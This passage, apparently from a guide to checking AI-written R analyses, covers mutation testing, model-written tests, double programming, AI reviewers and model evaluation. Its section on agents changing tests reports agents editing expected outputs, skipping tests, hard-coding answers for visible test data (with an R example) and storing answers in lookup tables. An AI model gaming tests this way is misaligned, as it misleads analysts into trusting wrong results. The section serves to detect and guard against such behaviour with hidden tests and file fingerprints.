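The analyst starts with code that passes its tests, makes one small change, reruns the tests and records whether any fail. The analyst then restores the original code and repeats the process with a different change. Each changed version is called a mutant. A mutant is caught if any test fails and survives if they all pass.

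Here are ten mutants of `high_shares()` and their results on the six test visits:

| Change to the code | Shares | Test |
|---|---|---|
| `%in%` becomes `==` | 0.5, 0.5 | fails |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | passes |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 1 | fails |
| No condition on score | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | fails |
| No condition on site | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | passes |
| No `ungroup()` | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | fails |
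| `group_by(arm)` only | 0.75, 0.25 | fails |
| `/` becomes `*` | 8, 4, 4 | fails |
| `sum(n)` becomes `max(n)` | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | fails |
| `left_join` becomes `inner_join` | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | passes |

The test catches seven of the ten. Of the three that pass, the one with `inner_join()` gives the same result as the original on any data. A left join keeps a visit that has no score, but the filter on the next line removes it. An inner join removes the same visit one step earlier. A mutant that always behaves like the original is called an equivalent mutant. No test could catch it, so it shouldn't count against the tests:

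mutation score = mutants caught / mutants that change behaviour = 7 / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.78

The other two survivors reveal gaps in the test data that the analyst can fill. The mutant with `>` survived because no score is exactly 10. The one without the site condition survived because the only visit at site C has a low score, which the other condition removes anyway. Changing visit 2's score from 15 to 10 and visit 6's from 5 to 30 fills both gaps. The correct shares stay the same, but the test now catches all nine mutants that matter.

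The same mutants show how much stronger some tests are than others, even though they all have 100% coverage:

| Test | Mutants caught | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The shares are numbers | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| The shares sum to 1 | 3 of 9 | 0.33 |
| The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| The same, with the two changed scores | 9 of 9 | 1 |

muttest's *Mutator Reference and Choosing the Right Mutators*, a guide to an R package for mutation testing, has another example of a check that is too loose. The average distance of 1, 3 and 5 from 3 is 1.33. If a mutant adds 3 to each number instead of subtracting it, the result is 6. A test that only requires the result not to be negative passes on both.

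### Mutation testing in R

Two R packages automate the process. muttest first appeared in May 2025, and *Package {muttest}* (Sobolewski, 2026) documents version 0.3.0 from July 2026. Donat-Bouillud (2026) published version 0.2.1 of the newer package, mutator, on CRAN in August, and version 0.3.1 passed CRAN's checks on November 19, 2026.

Both packages are mainly for people who write R packages. muttest works without further setup on a package with testthat tests, but an ordinary analysis script needs extra configuration. It may be simplest to put the script's functions and tests into a small package. For one short function, you can also make the changes by hand.

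The ready-made changes in muttest and mutator cover comparisons, arithmetic and `TRUE` or `FALSE` settings, among others. mutator can also drop arguments such as `na.rm`. Neither has a ready-made change for some common mistakes in data analysis, such as replacing `%in%` with `==` or one join with another, but muttest lets users define their own:

```r
library(muttest)
plan <- muttest_plan(
  source_files = "R/high_shares.R",
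  mutators = list(
    operator(">=", ">"),
    operator("%in%", "=="),
    call_name("ungroup", "identity"),
    call_name("left_join", "inner_join")))
muttest(plan, "tests/testthat")
```

Replacing `ungroup()` with `identity()` has the same effect as deleting that step, because `identity()` returns its input unchanged. With the original six test visits, the test should catch two of these four mutants. muttest includes equivalent mutants in the total, so it would report 50%, although the test would catch two of the three mutants that aren't equivalent.

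Someone therefore has to look through the survivors, and there can be many. mutator's documentation describes a trial on seven R packages in which 3,996 of 9,414 mutants survived. A language model judged which survivors were equivalent. The developers checked 56 of its verdicts by hand and found that 45 of the 46 "equivalent" verdicts were right. Some changes rarely affect the result; 83% of the survivors that swapped `max()` and `pmax()`, or `min()` and `pmin()`, were equivalent.

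No program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code are equivalent, but an analyst can ask a model for a small table on which the surviving mutant and the original code give different results, then run both. If the results differ, the table is a useful addition to the tests. If several attempts find no difference, the mutant is probably equivalent, though a table that is harder to find may still show a difference.

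Mutation testing is slow because the tests run once for every mutant. A test that fits a slow statistical model is a poor candidate, and muttest's *What is Mutation Testing and Why Does it Matter?* recommends starting with fast tests.

A high mutation score shows that the tests detect changes to the code, but the original code may still be wrong. Suppose a model writes `score > 10` by mistake, runs the function on the improved test data and saves the output as the expected answer. The function leaves out visit 2, so the saved answer is three shares of one third. Changing `>` to `>=` corrects the code but makes this test fail, which counts as catching a mutant and raises the mutation score.

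### Tests by the model that wrote the code

When a model writes tests for its own script, the script can easily pass them all and still be wrong, as in Liu and colleagues' PySpark experiment. Other researchers have measured how much of this problem comes from letting the model see faulty code while it writes the tests.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen gave 11 models either the buggy or the corrected version of the same 318 Java methods and asked for tests. They ran every test on both versions. A test that passed only on the buggy version must have treated the wrong behaviour as correct, and one that passed only on the corrected version had exposed the bug.

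They also tried replacing the buggy code with a short description of what it was meant to do. The model wrote this description from the buggy code. In one version, the model first had to look for errors in the code.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that expected the bug | Tests that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
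| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, after a search for errors | 1.91% | 4.98% |

The percentages are low because most tests check behaviour that the bug doesn't affect. When models could see the buggy code, they wrote more tests that confirmed the bug than tests that exposed it. Giving them a description as well hardly helped. Removing the code helped more, but even the best approach exposed the bug in only 87 of the 318 methods on average, compared with 45 for the buggy code alone. One reason is that the descriptions sometimes repeated the bug. The researchers read descriptions from two of the models and found the original bug in 15% of one model's and 21% of the other's.

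Better models may not solve this. Models that reason before answering wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behavior (4.6%, against 2.9% for the others), perhaps because they followed the faulty code more accurately. But these models date from 2025, and current ones may be better at noticing that code contradicts its purpose.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied code closer to data analysis. They planted small faults in pandas and two scientific Python libraries, SciPy and Qiskit, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code. The model could revise each test up to six times to make it pass.

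| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Exposed the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on faulty and correct code | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on faulty and correct code | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one case, the planted fault reversed a SciPy function's check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the error occurred. That test would fail if someone corrected the function, and an agent told to make all the tests pass might put the fault back.

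The procedure partly explains these results, because asking for tests that pass on faulty code discourages tests that expose the fault. Ordinary test-writing tools discard a test that still fails after several revisions. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these tests and found that between 11% and 14% of them had detected the planted fault. The rest failed because the tests themselves were wrong. Having the model report a failing test is therefore better than having it repair or delete the test, although most reports will be false alarms.

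Other measurements of model-written tests vary widely. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that these tests caught at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even when the model received written requirements and inputs that triggered the faults. However, the researchers had kept only the hardest faults. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing tests by people caught 17.2%. That comparison probably favours the model, because bugs in a project's history have often already got past the project's own tests. Still, the result is a good reason to have models write tests, as long as someone checks the tests' expected answers.

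### Agents that change the tests or fit the code to them

An agent can also get a passing result by changing the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways in which software agents have done this, including editing the expected output and marking tests to be skipped. Agents have also left the tests alone and written code that works only for the examples in them. In R, that could look like this:

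```r
high_shares <- function(visits, scores) {
  if (nrow(visits) == 6) {
    return(data.frame(share = c(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)))
  }
  # a faulty calculation for all other tables
}
```

The function passes the test on the six visits even if it gives wrong results on real data. A reader would quickly spot this trick in a short script, but it is harder to see when the code checks for a particular file name or patient number among hundreds of other lines.

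*SpecBench* (2026) measures such behaviour by giving agents one set of tests and hiding another. The researchers subtract the percentage of hidden tests the finished program passes from the percentage of visible tests it passes, so a program that passes all the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Some agents stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing code to calculate them.

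An agent can score higher on visible tests than on hidden ones without cheating. The visible tests in SpecBench check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine several, and some programs had features that worked separately but not together. Both cheating and this kind of failure matter to someone who needs a correct analysis.

### Fixed answers and hidden tests

The most direct remedy is for a person to set the expected answers from the request or the analysis plan before anyone writes the code. To check that the agent hasn't changed them, the analyst can run `tools::md5sum()` on the test file before the agent starts and after it finishes. The function computes a fingerprint of the file, which changes if the file is edited.

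If a model writes the tests, it should do so in a new conversation, with the request and a description of the columns but without the script. Zhao and colleagues had to reconstruct each method's purpose from buggy code, but an analyst already has the original request. A person should still check each expected value.

That person can misread the request, though. They might think that "what share of them" refers to the visits at each site and write down 1, 0.5 and 0.5 as the expected answers. A function without `ungroup()` would then pass, and the correct one would fail. The plan can prevent this by stating what each share is a fraction of. It also helps if the person who wrote the request, or someone else who knows the data, works out the answers.

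Hidden tests protect against code that fits only the examples the agent has seen. The analyst keeps a second table and its correct results outside any folder the agent can read, and tests the code on that table only when the agent has finished. The second table should combine difficulties that the visible tests check separately. For `high_shares()`, it could have a different number of rows in a different order, a score of exactly 10, a visit with no score and a high score at site C.

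If the code fails a hidden test, the analyst can tell the agent which requirement the code missed without showing it the test's table. Once the agent has seen the table and the answers, it can fit the code to them too, so the analyst needs a new hidden test for the next version.

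## Do a second version or an AI reviewer catch what tests miss?

A test covers only what somebody thought to check. A second version of the analysis, written separately, can reveal mistakes nobody anticipated when its results differ from the first. An AI reviewer may also find these mistakes, without producing a second result. Both are good at catching slips, such as a wrong operator, but they can miss a misunderstanding that the writer and the checker share.

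### Comparing two versions

In independent reprogramming, two people or models write the same analysis from the same request, without seeing each other's code, and then compare results. Statisticians who work on clinical trials call this double programming. Suppose one model writes the filter with the recycling bug, and another excludes site C in base R:

```r
a <- visits |> filter(site == c("A", "B"))
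b <- visits[visits$site != "C", ]

arm_diff(a)
#> 3
arm_diff(b)
#> 2.666667
setdiff(b$id, a$id)
#> 2 5
```

The last line lists the two visits that only the second version kept. They are at sites A and B, so the first version is wrong.

Comparing the rows is useful even when the final numbers match, because two different bugs can give the same number. The inner join that loses patient 2 also changes the difference to 3. If one version had that bug and the other had the recycling bug, their answers would match, but one would have used five visits and the other four.

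How much protection a second version gives depends on whether the two tend to fail together. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the versions always fail together, the chance that both are wrong is:

p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

If two versions are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability *p² + ρp(1 − p)*. This follows from the definition of correlation. The joint failure rate can exceed *p²*, the rate for independent errors, by at most *p(1 − p)*, and *ρ* is the fraction of that maximum that occurs. If each version is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time.

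| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 81% | 85.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Both versions wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Chance of error if they agree | up to 1.2% | up to 6.0% |

The last row matters most to an analyst, who sees only whether the results agree. Agreement lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to about 1% if the errors are independent, but only to 6% if their correlation is 0.5. These figures are upper limits because two wrong versions may disagree with each other, although a shared mistake usually gives the same wrong number.

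Correlated errors also make the comparison look better than it is. The versions disagree 9% of the time instead of 18%, so the analyst has fewer discrepancies to investigate and more errors go undetected.

When two agents that are each wrong 3% of the time give the same answer, the chance that it is wrong is at most 0.1% if their errors are independent and at most 1.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

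### Do separate runs make separate mistakes?

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran the same analysis 480 times, ten times in each of 48 configurations. The configurations combined six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, two ways of prompting, and four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.

The data were 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine the files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and plot the results. They wrote their code in Python. The researchers worded the instructions as a manager might for a junior analyst, leaving some details open.

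Runs with identical settings often gave different estimates, even at temperature zero. The regression slopes varied in size and sign. Most runs would still have led to the conclusion that there was no clear relationship, but a few could have led someone to report a statistically significant one. A second run can therefore expose a doubtful result, even with the same model and prompt.

But the estimates formed clusters, which independent random slips would be unlikely to produce. The main differences arose when the models prepared the data. For example, some excluded certain files or dropped records with no organisation name, and the way they sorted the records affected which one counted as a person's first appointment. Two runs that make the same choices will agree, whether or not the choices are sensible. When a model's reappointment rate differed from a human analyst's, it was almost always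 lower.

Failures can be strongly correlated across runs. When Gemini Flash 3 wrote the whole analysis as one script, every run finished, but when it wrote a separate script for each step, all 40 runs failed at the second step because the code handled file paths incorrectly. That failure was obvious, but silent errors can also repeat. In the London eye study, six runs left out the same 184 eyes.

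Taking the most common answer from many runs is therefore risky, because the runs that agree may share a mistake. Cui and Alexander recommend looking at the whole distribution of results and using models from at least two companies. Their experiment doesn't give a value for *ρ*, partly because they don't treat every difference from the human analysis as an error. It also covers only one task, and the models, unlike agents, couldn't run and revise their code.

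An analyst can make two versions more independent by giving each model the original request and hiding the other's script and result. Agents that see an expected number may copy it, as some did when Alizadeh and colleagues gave them the published paper.

Even then, both models may miss the same thing in the data. For example, `head(visits)` shows the first six rows, which all come from sites A and B. Two models that use only this preview might both leave the table unfiltered and report 3.42.

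### Writing the analysis in R, Stata and Python

In *Claude Code 24*, the economist Scott Cunningham proposes having an agent write the whole analysis in Stata, R and Python and check that the results match. He argues that a model's coding errors are like random measurement errors and that an error in one language is unrelated to errors in the others. If each version were wrong 10% of the time, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time.

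Some errors do depend on the language. Cunningham's example is the Stata command `replace x = 10 if x > 10`, which is meant to cap values at 10. Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number, so the command also changes missing values to 10. In R, `x[x > 10] <- 10` leaves them missing. If the scores are 8, 12 and missing, the mean after capping is 9.33 in Stata and 9 in R (ignoring the missing value). Comparing the two means reveals the error.

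In *Claude Code Part 12*, Cunningham recommends matching results to at least six decimal places. This works for calculations that give the same answer every time, such as joins, averages and ordinary regressions. It doesn't work for methods that use random numbers, such as the bootstrap (which repeatedly resamples the data), because each language draws different numbers.

Repeating the analysis in a second language does not catch a misreading of the task. In *Claude Code 33*, Cunningham describes a case in which Claude was supposed to calculate a difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group. Claude calculated only the difference between the groups and presented the result confidently.

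Suppose average income rises from 10 to 14 in towns with a new policy, and from 8 to 11 in other towns. The difference-in-differences is (14 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 1, but the difference between the groups after the policy is 14 − 11 = 3. A model that mistakenly calculates the second figure instead of the first, then translates its code, will report exactly 3 in all three languages.

The arithmetic changes if only some errors are independent. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of being wrong, which includes a 4% chance that the request misleads every version in the same way. The other errors are independent slips.

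| Number of versions | All wrong, if all errors are independent | All wrong, with a 4% shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.0% |

A second version removes most of the independent errors, and a third removes few more. No number of versions could bring the risk below 4%. After two versions, the analyst's time is better spent making the request clearer or asking someone who knows the data to read it.

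Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, use a second version for the narrower purpose of checking a model's description of its own analysis. One model writes the code and a list of the steps in its analysis. Another model, the inspector, writes new code from those steps, with only minimal added context, such as the names of the data files. If the results match, the steps probably describe the first model's code accurately, so a person can read the steps instead of the code.

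This method could catch the kind of error found in the London study, where the code included the number of injections although the plan left it out. An inspector working from the plan would probably have left it out too and obtained a different hazard ratio. The inspector can't tell whether the steps answer the right question, so a person still has to judge that. Zeng and colleagues tested the method with five models on 1,032 tasks and found that more reproducible analyses tended to be more accurate, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

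### What to do when two versions disagree

A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong. According to an article in *The Economist* that Cowen quotes, Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI redo the analyses in 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the methods. Problems with the AI's work caused about as many of the discrepancies as problems with the original papers did. With better models, more of the problems were in the original papers.

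Both versions may also be defensible, since competent people can disagree when a question leaves choices open. Cui and Alexander cite an experiment in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data to see whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

To find the cause, the analyst can compare the versions step by step, starting with the number of rows after each join and filter, until they first differ. The analyst can then check whether the request specifies what to do at that step. If the request is for "sites A and B" and one version has dropped visits at those sites, that version has a bug. If one version pools the sites and the other averages the differences within sites, as with the results of 2.67 and 5, the request may not specify which to use. Someone then has to decide which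 is wanted, add it to the request and rerun both versions. If neither choice is easy to justify, reporting both results is more honest than picking one.

Sometimes the rows and the model formula match but the results still differ, because the two versions use different packages. In *Six Packages, One Estimator* (Cunningham, 2026), Claude Code wrote 96 scripts to run 16 analyses in each of six packages. The packages offer versions of the same difference-in-differences method, and the data concern mental health centres and homicide in Brazil. This table shows the estimated effect on the homicide rate in two of the analyses:

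| Package | Language | No extra variables | With the population variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| did | R | 0.3105 | 0.68 |
| ddml | R | 0.3105 | 0.45 |
| csdid | Stata | 0.3107 | 1.15 |
| csdid2 | Stata | 0.3105 | 0.47 |
| differences | Python | 0.3105 | 0.79 |

The packages agreed closely until Cunningham added a population variable with values of around 10 billion. Other variables had values below 1, and differences in scale this large can make the calculation numerically unstable. Each package handled the problem differently, and none warned the user about the scale. The sixth package, diff-diff in Python, agreed with the others when the analysis had no extra variables but failed silently in most of the analyses that had them.

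In nine of the 16 analyses, R's did package returned an effect of exactly zero, with a missing standard error and no warning. A reader could have taken this as evidence that the centres had no effect. Rescaling every variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 removed the zeros, and one estimate changed from 0 to 0.721.

The packages still disagreed after rescaling, partly because some places had extreme values. They also aren't quite interchangeable, although Cunningham describes the experiment as leaving the analyst no discretion. The Stata packages use a different version of the method by default, and ddml fits its models with machine learning. So some of the disagreement comes from a choice of method that the user makes, perhaps unknowingly, by choosing a package. A second version of the code that used the same R package would not have revealed any of the disagreement between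 packages.

If the analyst can't explain a mismatch, the result isn't ready to use. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) similarly says that if an AI's attempt to reproduce published results still shows a discrepancy after several rounds of debugging, a person should investigate more closely, but the discrepancy doesn't by itself show that the original paper is wrong.

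### How good are AI reviewers?

An AI reviewer reads a script or a paper and lists possible errors. Its recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. High recall alone doesn't show that a reviewer is good, because one that flags everything as wrong finds every error.

*FinVerBench* (2026) gave models a checklist for reviewing financial statements, some of which had planted errors. In seven of the 14 complete runs, the model reported an error in every statement, so it had 100% recall but also flagged every correct statement. Claude Sonnet 4 also found all 62 errors, but with no false alarms on 43 correct statements. Recall alone therefore can't distinguish a useful reviewer from one that flags everything.

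False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose an agent writes 100 scripts and 3 have silent errors. A reviewer with 99% recall will probably find all 3. If it also flags 10% of the correct scripts, that adds about 10 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged scripts have errors. An analyst who keeps finding nothing wrong with flagged scripts may stop taking the reviewer seriously.

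*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a benchmark that measures how well AI reviewers find known types of error in papers that evaluate policies. In early 2025, the first models trained to reason before answering had a recall of about 30%. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and one configuration, Codex 5.6 Sol, reached 99% in July.

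The lowest price for finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 over a year. Combinations of models, most of them with publicly available weights, were especially good value.

The 99% applies to papers with one error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, perhaps because a reviewer that has found one problem searches less thoroughly for others. This is a serious limitation for checking code, where errors often cluster. After correcting a script, the analyst should therefore run the whole review again in a new conversation.

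Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the AI reviewers' confidence scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often the reviewers were right. A confidence score of 95% is therefore not a good reason to skip a human check.

The researchers measured false alarms with a different configuration, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it. An expert judged whether the errors it reported were real. The model with 99% recall therefore has no precision figure of its own, and the recall and precision figures can't be combined into an overall accuracy.

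CRED also covers much more than code. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give the example of a paper that claims to use certain census data, run a certain regression and find an effect of 15 percentage points. A reviewer should check all three claims, but only some depend on how the code is written. The 99% recall therefore applies to research papers in general, and recall for silent errors in R scripts could be lower or higher.

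Recall may be lower partly because an agent has usually revised its script before anyone else sees it. The errors that remain are the ones it missed, and a reviewer based on the same model may miss them too. Using another company's model as the reviewer may help, for the same reason it helps with second versions.

Papers with real errors may also be harder than papers in a benchmark. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models from early 2025 on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the 91. Current models would surely do better. The 6.1% may be low partly because the list contained only errors that people had already found, so any other real problem the model reported counted as a false alarm.

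Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's own project generated the 1,000 AI-written papers between January and April 2026, and 842 of them had at least one severe error. *The Economist* warned that this 84% isn't directly comparable with the 10% of published papers in which its check with Refine found a grave error. The two sets of papers were selected and checked differently, "severe" and "grave" may not mean the same thing, and an AI reviewer's false alarms could have raised the figure for the AI-written papers. The passage Cowen quotes adds that Refine raised 4,158 issues in the 100 papers it checked, about 42 per paper. Deciding which ones matter is therefore a large part of the work.

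### Reviewers that check code

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues provide evidence closer to code review in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their agent, AuditOwl, compared 100 machine learning papers with their code, which was available for 87. It reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper.

To reduce false alarms, a second pass tried to disprove each finding. For about half of the discrepancies, the agent also wrote a small program demonstrating the problem, so that a person could run it instead of trusting the agent's explanation. Eleven researchers judged 120 of the findings and considered only two incorrect and another ten trivial. This precision is impressive, but it doesn't show how many errors the agent missed. Many of the discrepancies also involved missing code or differences between the paper and the code, which aren't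 always calculation errors.

An analyst can ask for the same kind of evidence in R. If a reviewer thinks a join duplicates patients, it should provide a line such as `ages$id[duplicated(ages$id)]`, which prints the repeated patient numbers. If there are none, the complaint was a false alarm.

Another way to reduce mistakes is to accept a result only if two different kinds of checker approve it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) did this for numbers in papers written by AI agents, checking whether each number could be traced to the evidence for it. Claude Opus 5.5 approved 102 numbers, 11 of them wrongly. When an ordinary program with fixed rules also had to approve each number, only 52 passed, one of them wrongly. However, 43 of about 94 sound numbers didn't pass and needed a person to check them. That extra work is worthwhile when a wrong number would have serious consequences, but not when the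 analyst has hundreds of routine figures and little time.

Singh and colleagues at the World Bank have turned their code review checklists into a skill, a set of instructions that an agent follows the same way each time. People used to review each other's code with these checklists, but only about 15 took part each quarter. Researchers can now run more than 60 checks whenever their code is ready.

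The review has two phases. In the first, after the researcher confirms that the folder contains no confidential data, the agent reads the code and documentation without running the code, opening the data or changing any files. For each problem, it reports the location, a severity rating based on how much the problem could affect the research, and whether the agent could fix it. The agent can fix mechanical errors once the researcher approves, but the researcher makes decisions such as which people to include in the sample. The second phase begins once the researcher has chosen what to fix, and the agent records every change so that the researcher can reverse it.

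Singh and colleagues tested the skill on a small invented package with three silent errors: a faulty merge, a step that kept only the first record for each duplicate ID, and the comment describing clustered standard errors that the code didn't compute. The skill found all three, along with a file path that would work on only one computer. This shows that it can do what it was designed for, but one small package isn't enough to show how often it misses errors in a real project or raises false alarms.

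Long checklists make false alarms more likely. If each of 60 checks has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on faultless code is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

False alarms are tolerable if the researcher can dismiss each one in a minute, so it helps if every finding includes exact line numbers and a reason.

An agent that doesn't open the data protects confidential information but can find fewer problems. It could detect that `left_join(ages, by = "id")` has no protection against duplicates, but not that patient 4 appears twice or that the word "missing" in one row has turned the scores into text. The agent could write an assertion for each possible problem, and the analyst could then run the assertions on the real data.

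A reviewer also needs the original request. Without it, the script that lacks a filter for sites A and B looks like a valid comparison of two treatment arms.

Cunningham uses a similar procedure called Referee 2. A new session of Claude Code receives instructions to be critical, carries out five audits and writes a report, but never edits the code. Because the session is new, the reviewer doesn't see the conversation in which Claude justified its original choices. The analyst also has one script to check instead of two, since the reviewer doesn't edit the code.

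### Checks while an agent is working

An agent can also get warnings during the analysis. Yan and colleagues' system for this, RADAR, works by keeping a record of what the agent has seen and done. It is the system that rejected filters for values that didn't exist and joins without a key.

Before the analysis begins, RADAR records each data file's columns, typical values and structure, and whether it has examined all or only part of the file. The agent then does the analysis using eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. For a query or Python code, the agent has to name the inputs it uses and the result it creates. RADAR stores the details of each operation and what it returned, such as a table's columns and number of rows.

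When the agent submits a query, RADAR compares it with these records, and it rejects the query only if they show a definite conflict. The difference between a partial and a complete record is important here:

```r
unique(head(visits)$site)
#> "A" "B"
unique(visits$site)
#> "A" "B" "C"
```

If the agent filters for site C after seeing only the first six rows, RADAR does not reject the query, because site C may appear further down. A check that relied on those six rows would have rejected a correct filter. If the agent lists every value in the column and then filters for site D, which is not among them, RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the list.

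An empty query result is suspicious but may be correct, so RADAR shows the agent the values involved and lets it decide. RADAR can also try to repair a query that fails, but it rejects any repair that uses different data sources from the original. This stops RADAR from removing an error message by answering a different question without saying so.

Yan and colleagues also examined 580 runs in which an existing agent, DS-STAR, scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), it returned a wrong result that looked normal and reported no problem. DS-STAR has a model repeatedly check its work, so an AI reviewer had missed these errors. In one case, a join silently dropped a whole year of data. On the same task, RADAR's record of the agent's inspection showed that the year was missing, and the agent fixed the join.

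RADAR reduced silent errors to 289, but it reduced tasks with no answer by a larger proportion, from 84 to 24. Silent errors therefore rose from 83% to 92% of these two kinds of failure combined. RADAR users get more correct answers than DS-STAR users, but they still can't rely on a failure being visible.

RADAR's checks work only on forms of query it can interpret, and only when it has the necessary records. Otherwise it skips the check and lets the query run, so the lack of an objection doesn't mean the query passed.

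Analysts can get some of the same benefit in R without special software by asking the agent to print every distinct value of a column before filtering on it, and the number of rows before and after each join or filter. Saving this output in a log gives an AI reviewer evidence that the code alone doesn't contain. It also makes two versions easier to compare, because analysts can find the first step where the row counts differ.

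## How should models be compared on R work?

An analyst can compare models by giving each one the same tasks with known answers, running the code, and counting loud and silent failures separately. Public rankings are a useful start, but they rarely separate the two kinds of failure, and their tasks may not resemble the analyst's own. About 30 tasks are enough to reveal a large difference between models, but it takes hundreds to show that a model's silent failures are rare.

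### Building a set of tasks

Finished projects are the best source of test tasks because someone has already worked out the results. The mix of tasks should match the work the model will do. For example, a team that mostly joins patient records would learn little from testing how well a model draws maps.

Some of the tasks should contain faulty data. Posit (2026), the company behind the R editor RStudio, built an evaluation called bluffbench2 around such faults. An agent runs R in an ordinary-looking session and draws a plot that subtly shows a fault, such as a stuck sensor, a bad join or values filled in along a straight line. The agent earns a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted, and half a point for mentioning it only when the user asks what the plot shows. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the top score of 16% in July 2026. The faults were hard to see, and models usually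 mentioned more obvious ones.

Each task needs a complete request, the data and a reference answer, such as 2.67 for the `visits` task. The analyst should get the reference answer without help from any of the models being compared. Writing down likely wrong results also helps. For `visits`, a result of 3.42 suggests a missing site filter, and a result of 3 suggests the recycling bug.

Code from every model should be run with the same versions of R and its packages. A script that calls `filter_out()`, for example, fails on older versions of dplyr. renv records package versions in a file, and `renv::restore()` reinstalls them later. Every run should start in a new R session with a fresh copy of the data, because an object left over from one run can allow a faulty script to work in the next.

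The analyst should also record the exact model, its settings and the company that hosts it. Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* describes a 2026 study in the journal *Fish and Fisheries* that included Kimi K2, which several companies host. Kimi K2 performed much better when the researchers used a service that sends requests only to the best-performing hosts.

Finally, the report should give the loud and silent failures for each model. Here are invented results for two models on 100 tasks:

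| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84 | 84 |
| Loud failures | 14 | 4 |
| Silent failures | 2 | 12 |
| Complete answers that are wrong | 2.3% | 12.5% |

Both models are 84% accurate, but a complete answer from model B is about five times as likely to be wrong as one from model A. Most analysts would prefer model A, even though it fails to finish more often.

### The vitals package and An R Eval

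vitals is an R package for evaluating language models. Tidyverse's guide to it divides an evaluation into three parts. The dataset is a table with a column of requests, called `input`, and a column of correct answers or marking guidance, called `target`. The solver produces an answer to each request, and the scorer compares that answer with the target.

In this example, `tasks` is the dataset, and `model_a`, `model_b` and `grader` are connections to three language models:

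```r
library(vitals)
clinic <- Task$new(
  dataset = tasks,
  solver  = generate(),
  scorer  = model_graded_qa(partial_credit = TRUE,
                            scorer_chat = grader),
  name    = "Clinic tasks")

a <- clinic$clone()
a$eval(solver_chat = model_a, epochs = 3)
b <- clinic$clone()
b$eval(solver_chat = model_b, epochs = 3)
results <- vitals_bind(a = a, b = b)
```

`clone()` copies the evaluation so that both models get the same one, and `epochs = 3` runs every task three times. The scorer here is a grader, a language model that marks the answers. Unless the analyst chooses a grader, vitals has each model mark its own answers. Couch (2025) used the same grader for every model in *How Good Is Gemini 2.5 Pro at Writing R Code?* because models grade differently.

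`generate()` tests each model as a chatbot. To test an agent, the analyst has to give the solver a tool for running R.

vitals comes with a set of difficult R problems called An R Eval. It had 29 problems when Couch, in *Introducing vitals, a toolkit for evaluating LLM products in R*, announced the package's release. One problem uses `diamonds`, a practice table that comes with ggplot2, R's most popular plotting package. The existing code draws a bar for each quality of cut, with a height equal to the number of diamonds, and colours it by clarity. The request is to make the height show the proportion of diamonds with that cut.

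The marking guidance covers these changes to the code:

| Change | Mark |
|---|---|
| `y = after_stat(count) / sum(after_stat(count))` | correct |
| `y = after_stat(count / sum(count)), group = clarity` | correct |
| `y = ..prop.., group = clarity` | correct |
| `position = "fill"` | incorrect |

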